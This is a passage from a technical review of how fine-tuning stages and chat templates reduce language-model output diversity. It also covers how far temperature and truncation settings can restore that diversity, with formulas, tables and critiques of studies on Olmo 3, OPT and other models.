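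This is good evidence that raters' helpfulness scores rise with typicality, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason. Equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, completeness or tone, and a base model may well give higher probabilities to clear, fluent text that deserves its better rating.

The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula, because the paper fitted it to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.05$, direct substitution gives $\gamma = 12.4$, an extreme sharpening. For responses of 200 tokens, a bias of 0.57 on the per-token average is only 0.57/200 on the total, so $\gamma$ is about 1.06. Both figures assume that the reward is on the same scale as HelpSteer's ratings. The derivation also assumes that the model that defines typicality is the reference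 model in the KL penalty. In practice the reference is usually an SFT model, so the result would be a product of two different distributions.

The proof establishes that typicality bias sharpens the optimal output distribution, but the HelpSteer data don't show by how much. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve it, because that reward would reproduce the raters' preferences.

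### Direct preference optimization

With unlimited comparisons, DPO has the same ideal optimum as RLHF, so small values of $\beta$ and raters' biases have the same effects. Its behaviour on limited data is different. Let $m$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which measures how much more the model has come to favour the preferred response than the reference model did. The gradient is

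$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \ln \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \ln \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as $m$ grows but never reaches zero. Preference datasets often record just one winner per pair, with no opposing votes. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as $m$ increases, and it approaches its minimum only as the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the preferred one's approaches zero. Unless early stopping or the need to fit other examples prevented it, this would happen at any $\beta$, even if 30% of people would have chosen the rejected response.

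The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it can improve while both responses become less likely. Suppose each starts at 0.10 and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the preferred response falls to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.001, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.52. Almost 15% of the model's probability has moved to responses that nobody compared. If each response had its own independent score, the two couldn't fall together, because the gradient would raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's. In a neural network, similar responses share parameters, so lowering one can also lower the other.

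Karouzos and colleagues cite Ma and colleagues, who describe an imbalance in DPO's gradient that suppresses rejected responses, and Razin and colleagues, who describe shifts of probability to unintended outputs. These effects don't always narrow the distribution, because the displaced probability may go to many responses rather than a few.

### Verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, researchers often track diversity through Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then Pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. At the ideal optimum it could never be lower than in the reference model, because the chance of a correct answer becomes

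$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

This success rate is never below $p$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a problem that the reference model solved once in a million attempts would be solved 99.8% of the time. Actual models fall far short of this, and their Pass@k often drops for large $k$. The training process must therefore cause that drop.

Fine-tuning can narrow the output distribution partly because narrowing spreads from one question to another. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on mathematics problems and compared every answer the models gave during training with the same number of answers sampled from the starting models. The models being trained solved new problems faster at first, but eventually solved fewer of the training problems than the starting models did.

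Song and colleagues found that models being trained with the GRPO algorithm gave fewer different answers to unsolved problems, on average, than the starting models did. GRPO makes several attempts at each problem and scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If all the attempts fail, every score is zero and the reward doesn't change the model. If problems were independent of each other, the model would therefore go on answering an unsolved problem as it had before training. But the model became more certain on the problems it could solve, and this change carried over to the unsolved ones through shared parameters. A problem counted as unsolved only while every answer to it was wrong, so the averages for the starting models and the models in training may cover somewhat different problems.

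This experiment also bears on the dispute over reverse KL. Diversity fell even though, as Song and colleagues note, the usual way of implementing GRPO's penalty accidentally minimizes a forward KL divergence.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, focus on problems that the model can already solve. Training typically uses eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate Pass@256 is within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. Further training on that problem can't raise Pass@256 noticeably, but it still concentrates probability on the most common solutions.

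In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on a standard set of mathematics problems for 20 epochs, or passes over the data. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the later training went to problems it already solved almost every time. On two harder benchmarks, average Pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

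Chen and colleagues support their account with an experiment in which they trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, so updates could only make the sampled wrong attempts less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. When they trained on problems with higher success rates, Pass@256 fell, and the decline grew with the success rate. Ordinary training made some previously unsolvable problems solvable, but it made a larger number of solvable ones unsolvable. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when a model has learned something new.

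They do understate how much a model can still improve on a problem after a single success, because some successes are lucky. A model with a true success rate of 0.2% on a problem has about a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Its Pass@256 on that problem is only about 40%, so training on it could still raise Pass@256 a good deal.

### Chat templates

The format of a prompt can also narrow a fine-tuned model's responses. Chat models receive prompts inside a template, with special markers that show where the user's message and the assistant's reply begin. Because these markers appear throughout the fine-tuning examples, the model can learn to associate them with the style of response in those examples. The narrowing may be weaker or absent when the same request is sent as plain text.

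Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested how the chat template affects diversity by keeping each model's weights fixed and changing only the format of the prompt. They used five fine-tuned models and nine tasks, sampling at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9. Prompts without the template gave more diverse output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When the models wrote endings for short stories from the ROCStory dataset, the average embedding distance between responses was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 0.18 and 0.37 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

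The scores for the three most open-ended tasks are harder to interpret. The paper defines them as normalized entropies, which can't exceed 1, but reports values as high as 4.8. The embedding distances don't have this problem, and they are higher without the template in 29 of 30 cases.

Yun and colleagues also tested formats between these extremes. A template with meaningless markers in place of the real ones still reduced diversity, and so did a plain-text prompt with only the words "user" and "assistant" around the request. The model therefore seems to respond to the general format of a conversation and not only to particular tokens. Per-token entropy was also lower with a template, especially near the start of the response.

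This is direct evidence about trained models and requires no assumption about an optimum. It shows that some of the narrowing depends on the prompt, so a model can have a more varied distribution for a plain request than for the same request in a template. It is less clear how much of the added variety is useful. Without the template, a chat model may drift off the task or continue the prompt instead of answering it, and embedding distance would count that as diversity too.

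## Measured changes in diversity at each stage of fine-tuning

Researchers test which stage of fine-tuning narrows a model's output by saving a copy of the model after each stage (a checkpoint), giving every checkpoint the same prompts, and measuring how diverse the responses are. Three teams did this with different models and attributed the narrowing to different stages.

### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

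Kirk and colleagues studied LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, mainly on summarizing Reddit posts. They first ran one pass of SFT on about 120,000 posts with summaries, updating only the last fifth of the model's layers. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries, and used it to train the SFT model further with PPO. For a third version, best-of-16, they did no further training, but sampled 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest score from the reward model.

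The study did not measure the base model's diversity, so its results show how RLHF changes the diversity of an SFT model's output, but not whether SFT had already reduced it.

Per-prompt diversity was much lower after RLHF than after SFT on two of the three scores, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) and embedding distance. The third score, based on natural language inference (NLI), barely differed. Across prompts, RLHF also scored lower, but by much less. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with OPT models of five sizes, which gave these embedding distances:

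| OPT size | Per prompt, SFT | Per prompt, RLHF | Across prompts, SFT | Across prompts, best-of-N | Across prompts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 350M | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.3B | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 2.7B | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 6.7B | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

In the OPT models, RLHF reduced embedding distance within prompts by 69% to 87% relative to SFT. Across prompts, embedding distance fell by at most 0.10, in the smallest model, and did not fall in the largest. EAD across prompts fell from 0.86 to 0.69 in the smallest model, but by no more than 0.01 in the others. Kirk and colleagues describe their LLaMA result as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes mode collapse across prompts. The OPT results suggest that this effect is small and may not occur in larger models,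 while the drop within prompts is large at every size.

In a side experiment on the three smallest OPT models, the reward models agreed with the human choice between two summaries 48%, 50% and 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet per-prompt diversity fell about as far at these sizes as at 2.7 billion parameters. Training against a nearly arbitrary score was apparently enough to reduce diversity, so human preferences between summaries probably had little to do with the drop in these models.

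Kirk and colleagues used best-of-16 to separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of reinforcement learning. With LLaMA, its across-prompt diversity was similar to the SFT model's or higher on EAD and embedding distance, so they conclude that using a reward model can't fully explain the drop under RLHF. The OPT results support this less clearly, because best-of-64 was slightly less diverse than SFT at every model size and less diverse than RLHF at 6.7 billion parameters.

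Best-of-16 also selects much less strongly for reward than RLHF does. A summary can be picked only if it is among the 16 candidates, so its probability can rise at most sixteenfold. The RLHF objective has no such limit. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.5 would multiply one summary's odds against another by about 22,000 at the optimum. A difference between the two methods might therefore come from the strength of the selection rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The per-prompt comparison, where RLHF had its largest effect, did not include best-of-16.

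Kirk and colleagues also tried KL penalties of $\beta$ = 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Higher penalties gave lower per-prompt diversity, and generally worse summaries too. At the optimum, a much larger penalty should instead keep the model's diversity closer to the SFT model's. Kirk and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but it is a good reason not to assume that a trained model resembles the optimum.

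The diversity findings come only from summarization. Kirk and colleagues also ran initial experiments on instruction following, using models that other researchers had trained, and saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect that their diversity measures work better on short texts and that the RLHF models' longer responses confounded the comparison.

### Stories from five model families

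*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B on story writing. For the two OLMo families, the developers had also released checkpoints from the stages in between, which made it possible to trace the loss of diversity to a particular stage.

When asked to write a story, base models often produced repetitive text or something that wasn't a story, so Peeperkorn and colleagues gave every model the first 20 tokens of a story written by a person. They chose 53 prompts that each had at least 50 human stories from a Reddit forum for writing exercises, and had the models continue 50 different openings per prompt. They sampled up to 500 tokens per story, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95.

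All five fine-tuned models produced less diverse text than their base models on every score, in both wording and meaning. Using the chat template typically lowered diversity further, consistent with the experiments by Yun and colleagues. In OLMo and OLMo 2, diversity fell most during DPO.

After fine-tuning, lexical diversity fell in Peeperkorn and colleagues' study, but the EAD of Olmo 3's stories more than tripled. The choice of score could explain the difference. Peeperkorn and colleagues applied the Vendi Score to counts of words and short phrases. This mostly measures how much the stories differ from each other, so it would be less sensitive than EAD to loops within a story. The human openings probably also helped the base models avoid loops.

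Each of the 50 stories has a different opening, and so a slightly different prompt. The spread of the stories therefore reflects both how much continuations of the same opening vary and how much the story depends on the opening. Fine-tuning could reduce either. With only one story per opening, the scores can't separate the two, so they don't quite measure per-prompt diversity in Kirk and colleagues' sense.

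### Three training routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, testing 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model. Three belong to the Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and three to the Instruct version, which answers directly. Both versions were trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in that order. Six more, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

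The 15 tasks cover summarization, programming, mathematics, instruction following, stories and contested questions. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and each model generated 16 responses per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning text before scoring, so the scores apply only to final answers. The next table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

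| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The RL-Zero row averages the six variants. Every figure in the table is a share of the base model's diversity, so a loss at a late stage is a larger fraction of the diversity that remained when the stage began. DPO removed 23 of the 62 percentage points that Instruct had left, more than a third, and 4 of the 38 that Think had left, about a tenth.

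Karouzos and colleagues conclude that Think collapses at SFT and Instruct at DPO. The first half holds on every task. The second doesn't fit even the averages, since Instruct's score is 38% below the base model's after SFT and drops by only another 23 points at DPO. The averages also combine two very different groups of tasks:

| Task | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
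| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56% | −6% | −49% | −9% |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | −75% | −3% | −65% | −11% |
| Writing programs (HumanEval) | −73% | −7% | −73% | −4% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70% | −8% | −20% | −53% |
| Algebra (MATH) | −63% | +5% | −10% | −42% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −66% | −13% | −8% | −48% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | −64% | −6% | −39% | +21% |

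Instruct lost more diversity at DPO than at SFT on only six of the 15 tasks: two sets of news summaries, two sets of harder mathematics problems, TruthfulQA, and a test of predicting what a program returns. For stories, contested questions and everyday chat requests, where people are most likely to want variety, the drop by the end of SFT was several times larger than the drop at DPO. On GSM8K, DPO made Instruct's answers more varied, and reinforcement learning then removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

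### A confound in the Instruct results

Instruct's SFT started from the Think-SFT checkpoint, so the 38% loss is the net result of two rounds of SFT. The second round raised embedding distance on 13 of the 15 tasks, and the median task regained 40% of what the first round had removed. Outputs became less varied only on instruction following (IFEval) and chat requests (WildBench).

It is useful to know that SFT widened the output of a model that earlier SFT had narrowed. But the shared starting point weakens the comparison of the two routes as a test of training data. The two datasets differ in how many models wrote them, but also in whether they contain reasoning and what kinds of task they cover. The DPO data differs too. Karouzos and colleagues mostly write that the loss "co-varies" with data composition, which is fair, but in their abstract they make the stronger claim that data composition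 determines the collapse. A cleaner test would apply SFT to the base model with data from two teachers and, separately, with data from many teachers, using the same prompts in both.

Some of the variety that Instruct regained was also of little use. On news summaries from CNN/DailyMail, a language model acting as judge preferred the summaries after Think's SFT to the reference summaries 97% of the time. After Instruct's SFT, embedding distance rose from 0.08 to 0.22, but the judge preferred the model's summaries only 20% of the time. DPO then raised that rate to 95% and brought the distance back to 0.08, so at least some of the variety it removed probably came from bad summaries. On Reddit posts, however, the summaries after Instruct's SFT were both more varied and more often preferred than those after Think's.

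### Reinforcement learning from the base model

On many tasks, RL-Zero's training hardly changed the model. RL-Zero's stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A model that still behaves much like the base model will keep most of its variety, so RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning hardly affects diversity when it isn't preceded by SFT and DPO.

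A variant trained for longer with code rewards went from solving 1.6% of HumanEval problems on a single attempt to solving 66.5%, while its embedding distance rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44. A model can therefore improve greatly without its outputs becoming less spread out overall, although this distance includes the programs that failed.

Karouzos and colleagues also compared kinds of reward. The variant trained with instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and the one trained with code rewards kept 88%. They take this as a sign that stricter rewards narrow output more. But much of the difference comes from one task, predicting a program's output, on which the instruction-following variant's diversity score was twice the base model's. Without that task, the figures are about 93% and 89%.

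The final-stage results for the other two routes call for similar caution. Reinforcement learning raised Think's average by 4 points and lowered Instruct's by 5. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's diversity was already so low that it could only rise, while Instruct's could still fall. That may be right, but they had one published training run for each route, and another run could plausibly shift an average by a few points.

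Two of the study's checks support the much larger drop at SFT. The first compared the study's decoding settings with those the base model's developers recommend, temperature 1 and top-p 0.7. The study's settings lowered the base model's embedding distance by 11% on average, far less than Think's 62% loss at SFT. The second check was for memorization, since a model that had memorized answers would give less varied ones. Between 7% and 30% of the text in six of the benchmarks also appears in the fine-tuning data. But Think's average loss at SFT was about 57% on those six tasks and 66% on the other nine, so memorization is unlikely to explain the drop.

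### Suppressing the reasoning

Think's answers might be alike because the model reasons to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each response, so that the model went straight to its answer. If the reasoning text caused the similarity, removing it should have made the answers more varied.

On 12 of the 15 tasks, embedding distance changed by less than 0.06 in either direction, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93% to 75%. For stories, the distance rose from 0.20 to 0.25, still far below the base model's 0.54. These results support the paper's conclusion that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights and doesn't depend on the reasoning text.

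The paper reports that diversity did not recover on any task, but its summarization scores contradict this. The win rates in this table are measured against reference summaries.

| Summaries of | Distance, base model | Distance, Think | Distance, no reasoning | Win rate, Think | Win rate, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 38.2% | 12.5% |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 97.8% | 49.6% |
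| News (XSum) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 96.0% | 73.9% |

On Reddit posts, the model without reasoning was nearly as varied as the base model, but its summaries were worse than the base model's, which won 26% of the time. The added variety may be mostly summaries that went wrong in different ways. Think's SFT data also had no empty reasoning sections, so the test puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. The test doesn't measure variety in the reasoning, which could be high even when the answers are all alike.

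### Why the studies blame different stages

Part of the disagreement comes from where each comparison starts. Kirk and colleagues started from the SFT model, so any narrowing they found had to come from RLHF. If Karouzos and colleagues had started there too, they would have found only a small loss for Think and a large one at DPO for Instruct. They would have missed the largest loss on either route, because it came before that starting point.

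The SFT also differed. Kirk and colleagues trained on summaries by thousands of Reddit users, in a single pass, with most of the model frozen. Think was trained on responses from just two models. The two kinds of SFT therefore probably narrowed the output by different amounts. The order of the stages matters too. A stage that follows a large loss of diversity has less left to remove, and might have shown a much larger loss if it had come first.

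These differences don't fully explain the conflicting results for stories. Peeperkorn and colleagues found the largest loss of diversity at DPO in OLMo and OLMo 2. In Olmo 3, most of the loss occurred at SFT on both routes, with prompts from the same Reddit collection. The models, their training data and the sampling settings had all changed between generations.

The human openings may be another reason. When a base model strays from the task, its text is very varied, and some of it isn't a story at all. SFT is usually the first stage that teaches a model to stay on task, so when models are compared with the base model, losing this off-task text counts as a loss of diversity at SFT. Peeperkorn and colleagues used the openings to keep their base models on task, which should make the loss at SFT smaller and the loss at DPO relatively larger. Nobody in these studies tested this directly, but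 giving the Olmo 3 checkpoints the same openings would be an easy way to do it.

Other studies also disagree about which stage reduces diversity. Karouzos and colleagues cite O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), who attribute the loss in creative tasks to the reward step, and Dang and colleagues (2025), who attribute the loss in reasoning tasks to SFT. The studies differ so much in data, tasks and starting points that it makes little sense to ask which stage reduces diversity in general. All three stages can reduce it, and in Olmo 3 each also increased it on at least one task.

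### What the newer studies measured across prompts

The Olmo 3 study computed every score per prompt, so the scores show that 16 answers to the same question became more alike, but not whether answers to different questions did.

Peeperkorn and colleagues pooled stories from different prompts and compared them with human stories from the same forum, using an encoder to turn all the stories into vectors. They measured recall, the share of human stories that fall within the region covered by the model's stories, and precision, the share of the model's stories that fall within the region covered by the human ones. Fine-tuning lowered recall and raised precision, so the models covered less of the range of human stories, but a larger share of their output resembled human writing.

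This is evidence of narrowing over the whole set of prompts, but it doesn't repeat the measurement by Kirk and colleagues, who took one response per prompt. The pool contained 50 stories for each prompt, so recall could fall because those 50 became more alike, even if stories for different prompts stayed just as distinct. Of the three teams, only Kirk and colleagues measured across-prompt diversity separately, and their models are now several generations old. Researchers could repeat that measurement for Olmo 3 without generating new responses, by using the first of the 16 answers to each prompt.

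## What sampling settings can recover in base and fine-tuned models

If fine-tuning has made a model's answers too alike, raising the temperature may help, depending on how fine-tuning changed the probabilities. A single temperature setting can completely undo some changes, but others remain at any temperature. Comparing the base and fine-tuned models at only one temperature doesn't show which kind of change occurred.

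### The same temperature on two models

Suppose the four-city model is a base model, with probabilities of 0.6 for Valparaíso, 0.25 for Nairobi, 0.1 for Osaka and 0.05 for Quito. Suppose fine-tuning changes these to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The effective number of cities then depends on the temperature as follows:

| Temperature | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.99 | 1.01 | 49% |
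| 1 | 2.81 | 1.18 | 58% |
| 2 | 3.60 | 2.23 | 38% |

The weights are the same in every row, but the apparent loss from fine-tuning ranges from 38% to 58%.

If fine-tuning had instead squared each of the base model's probabilities and rescaled them, the results would be 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 and 0.01. At temperature 1, the effective number would fall from 2.8 to 1.7, a loss of 38%, but sampling the fine-tuned model at temperature 2 would restore the original probabilities exactly. The typicality bias that Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe would sharpen a distribution in this way, although it acts on whole responses rather than single tokens.

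Raising the temperature can also ruin the output. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this a significant drawback, because the tail of a model's distribution often contains many nonsensical tokens. Suppose both city models also assign a total probability of 0.1% to 10,000 nonsense tokens. At temperature 1, the base model has an effective number of 2.8 cities, and 0.1% of its answers are nonsense. The model with 97% on Valparaíso needs a temperature of about 2.7 to reach the same effective number, and at that temperature 94% of its answers are nonsense.

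A fair comparison therefore measures how diverse each model can be at the same quality, over a range of settings that includes truncation. If the decoding rule keeps only the four most likely tokens before raising the temperature, the fine-tuned model reaches 2.8 cities with no nonsense.

Similarly, Banayeeanzade and colleagues point out that different truncation rules best balance validity and diversity at different temperatures, so a rule's poor results at one temperature may only reflect a bad choice of temperature. Comparisons between models have the same problem.

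### How one setting could affect the Olmo 3 results

Karouzos and colleagues sampled all 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, although the developers recommend temperature 1 for the base model. Because every checkpoint used the same setting, any difference in scores must come from the weights, but the choice of setting could have made the loss of diversity look smaller or larger.

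The drop in diversity from the base model to Think could look smaller than it is because a low temperature reduces the base model's diversity. In the study's check, the low temperature lowered the base model's average embedding distance by 11%. If the base model had used its recommended settings and Think's scores had stayed the same, Think would have kept about 34% of the base model's diversity instead of 38%. The surprising rise in distinct wording (EAD) on stories would also have been smaller, about 2.2 times the base model's score instead of 3.5 times.

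Top-p could make the loss of diversity look larger by removing alternatives at confident steps. If a step has two candidate tokens and the software applies temperature first, a temperature of 0.6 raises any probability above about 85% to more than 95%, and top-p at 0.95 then removes the other token. Under these settings, the fine-tuned city model would name Valparaíso every time, while the base model would still produce three cities. At temperature 1 without truncation, 16 answers from the fine-tuned model would have a 39% chance of including another city. If fine-tuned models have more of these confident steps, as seems likely, the decoder causes some of the measured collapse.

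Matching quality is harder for stories. Think's stories beat the base model's in nearly every comparison, so there may be no setting at which the base model writes equally good ones. For algebra problems, the study compares two models at nearly equal accuracy. Think without its reasoning text and RL-Zero-Math, which had reinforcement learning but no SFT or DPO, both solved about 49% of the problems. RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15% from majority voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers, while Think without reasoning gained 7%. This suggests that Think lost variety unrelated to avoiding errors, although suppressing its reasoning puts it in an unfamiliar situation.

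Karouzos and colleagues' main experiments don't establish their conclusion that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". They tried removing the reasoning text, but sampled every fine-tuned model at a single temperature. A stronger test would raise the Think model's temperature, with various truncation settings, until its answers were no better than the base model's, and then compare the diversity of the two models' answers.

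### The range that temperature can reach

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* includes a set of proofs about what temperature can achieve in principle. They measure diversity through the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent responses to a prompt are identical. Its inverse is another kind of effective number, one that gives more weight to common responses than $e^H$ does. For a model distribution $q$ and a temperature $T$ applied to whole responses,

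$$q_T(y) = \frac{q(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_z q(z)^{1/T}}, \qquad N_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_y q_T(y)^2}$$

The four-city base model has a collision probability of 0.435 at temperature 1, so its reciprocal, $N_2$, is 2.3. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces $N_2$ to 1.4, and raising it to 2 increases $N_2$ to 3.3.

Raising $T$ never lowers $N_2$. Let $\beta = 1/T$ and $\psi(\beta) = \ln \sum_y q(y)^\beta$. The logarithm of the collision probability is then $\psi(2\beta) - 2\psi(\beta)$, and its derivative with respect to $\beta$ is $2[\psi'(2\beta) - \psi'(\beta)]$. This derivative is never negative, because the second derivative of $\psi$ is the variance of the log-probabilities and so $\psi'$ never decreases. Since raising $T$ lowers $\beta$, it never raises the collision probability.

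As the temperature approaches zero, $N_2$ approaches the number of responses that tie for most likely, which is usually 1. As the temperature grows without limit, $N_2$ approaches the number of responses with a nonzero probability. For the four cities, changing the temperature can set $N_2$ to any value between 1 and 4, but not outside that range.

Within this range, temperature also can't change the order of the responses:

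$$\ln\frac{q_T(a)}{q_T(b)} = \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{q(a)}{q(b)}$$

If response $a$ is more likely than response $b$ at one temperature, it is more likely at all of them. In the paper's example, a model gives six options probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.02, when the target is 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.30. The target's diversity, measured by $N_2$, is 4, and a temperature of about 1.5 brings the model's to 4 as well. But the model still favours the wrong options, giving the last a probability of only about 0.05 and the first 0.39.

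Adjusting a fine-tuned model's temperature can restore the base model's distribution only if fine-tuning raised all of the base model's probabilities to the same power. If fine-tuning made some good responses less likely than others that used to rank below them, no temperature will restore the original order.

The upper end of the range is of limited use. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a model without truncation can produce nearly any string up to its maximum length, and text at the highest possible diversity would be mostly gibberish. Truncation can make the limit very low. If top-k keeps two cities, raising the temperature afterwards cannot bring the effective number of cities above 2.

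A response can also be possible in theory but never appear in practice. If a set of responses has a total probability of $\varepsilon$, the chance that $M$ samples include any of them is at most $M\varepsilon$. For example, if the good answers that a fine-tuned model rarely produces have a total probability of one in a million, a thousand samples have at most a 0.1% chance of including one. Raising the temperature can make these answers more likely, but it doesn't take quality into account, so it can also make equally rare bad answers more likely.

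### When a higher temperature lowers diversity

These proofs assume that temperature is applied to whole responses. Actual decoders apply it to one token at a time, and diversity can then fall as the temperature rises. In the paper's example, a model ends its response immediately with probability 0.4 and continues with probability 0.6, picking one of 100 equally likely endings. The collision probability is $0.4^2 + 0.6^2/100$, or about 0.16, so $N_2$ is 6.1.

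A higher temperature moves the first choice towards 50–50 but doesn't change the relative probabilities of the 100 endings. The immediate stop, which always gives the same response, therefore becomes more common. $N_2$ falls towards 4.0, and the effective number based on entropy falls from 31 towards 20.

A model may have a short standard answer, such as a refusal, that it doesn't usually give. If the refusal starts with an unlikely token, a higher temperature may produce more refusals and fewer of the varied answers. The model would still be more random at each step, so a researcher who measured only token-level entropy could miss the loss of diversity.

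### How strongly a model responds to temperature

Banayeeanzade and colleagues credit Yang, Li and Holtzman with using the effective number of next tokens, also called the branching factor, to measure how many next steps are plausible.

A low branching factor doesn't necessarily mean that temperature has little effect. The rate at which entropy changes with temperature is

$$\frac{dH}{d\ln T} = \operatorname{Var}(\ln p)$$

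where $p$ is the distribution at the current temperature and the variance is weighted by the same probabilities. For ten equally likely tokens the variance is zero, so temperature does nothing. At temperature 1, it is 0.55 for the base city model and 0.61 for the fine-tuned one, so both respond about equally to a small change, even though their effective numbers are 2.8 and 1.2.

Changing the temperature has little effect when the probability is extremely concentrated. If a model gave Valparaíso 99.9% and divided the rest equally among the other three cities, the variance would be only 0.06. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would raise the effective number from 1.01 to 1.30, whereas it would rise from 1.18 to 2.23 for the model that gave Valparaíso 97%. A fine-tuned model with many steps like this would seem hardly affected by ordinary changes in temperature. A much higher temperature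 would affect it, but would also give more probability to nonsense at all the other steps.

### Valid tokens far down the ranking

The city examples assume that every good token is more likely than every bad one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested whether this holds in practice, as part of a study of 14 language models. They measured validity, the share of probability on valid (acceptable) responses, and diversity, the effective number of valid responses divided by the total number of valid responses. They call a token valid if it can still lead to a valid response, and they describe two ways next-token probabilities can prevent high scores on both measures.

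A model has an order problem if some invalid tokens are more likely than some valid ones. It has a shape problem if the probability of a token isn't proportional to the number of valid responses that begin with it. For example, four of the 50 US states begin with "New". If "New" and "Texas" are single tokens, a model asked for a random state should start with "New" 8% of the time and "Texas" 2%. A model that produced "Texas" 90% of the time would have a shape problem but no order problem, as long as every valid first token was still more likely than any invalid one.

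To check the order in open-ended writing, the researchers forced a model to use a particular token, let it finish the response by greedy decoding, and had another model judge the result. They counted a token as valid if the response passed a threshold of 9 out of 10 for grammar, meaning and overall quality. One test used the second token of a very short story that began with "In". These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-35B:

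| Rank of the token | Opening of the story | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "In 2045" | 10 |
| 201 | "In Obsidian City" | 10 |
| 208 | "Ineeded" | 7 |
| 507 | "Inebriated" | 10 |
| 23,606 | "In gone" | 7 |
| 35,007 | "In Darth Vader's castle" | 10 |

A sampling rule that keeps the most likely tokens could produce the Darth Vader story only if it kept more than 35,000 of them, including "gone" and "eeded".

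For each cutoff, the researchers measured precision, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall, the share of valid continuations that remain possible. In one step of a story, precision dropped sharply near the top of the ranking, while recall kept rising slowly far below it. They then examined up to three consecutive tokens, using ten randomly chosen prompts and positions. The best trade-off between precision and recall got worse with each additional token.

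Across nine model sizes from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, larger models had a slightly better overall trade-off between precision and recall. But when precision was fixed at 0.8, recall stayed low and didn't rise steadily with size.

These labels are approximate. The judge agreed with people on 81 of 100 responses, and a token that fails with greedy decoding might still lead to a good story with a different continuation. The researchers checked for this by sampling ten continuations per token, and the results hardly changed. The threshold is also strict. A story beginning "Inedible, the clock on the wall" scored 8 and counted as invalid, although some readers might accept it.

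### What a perfect filter recovers

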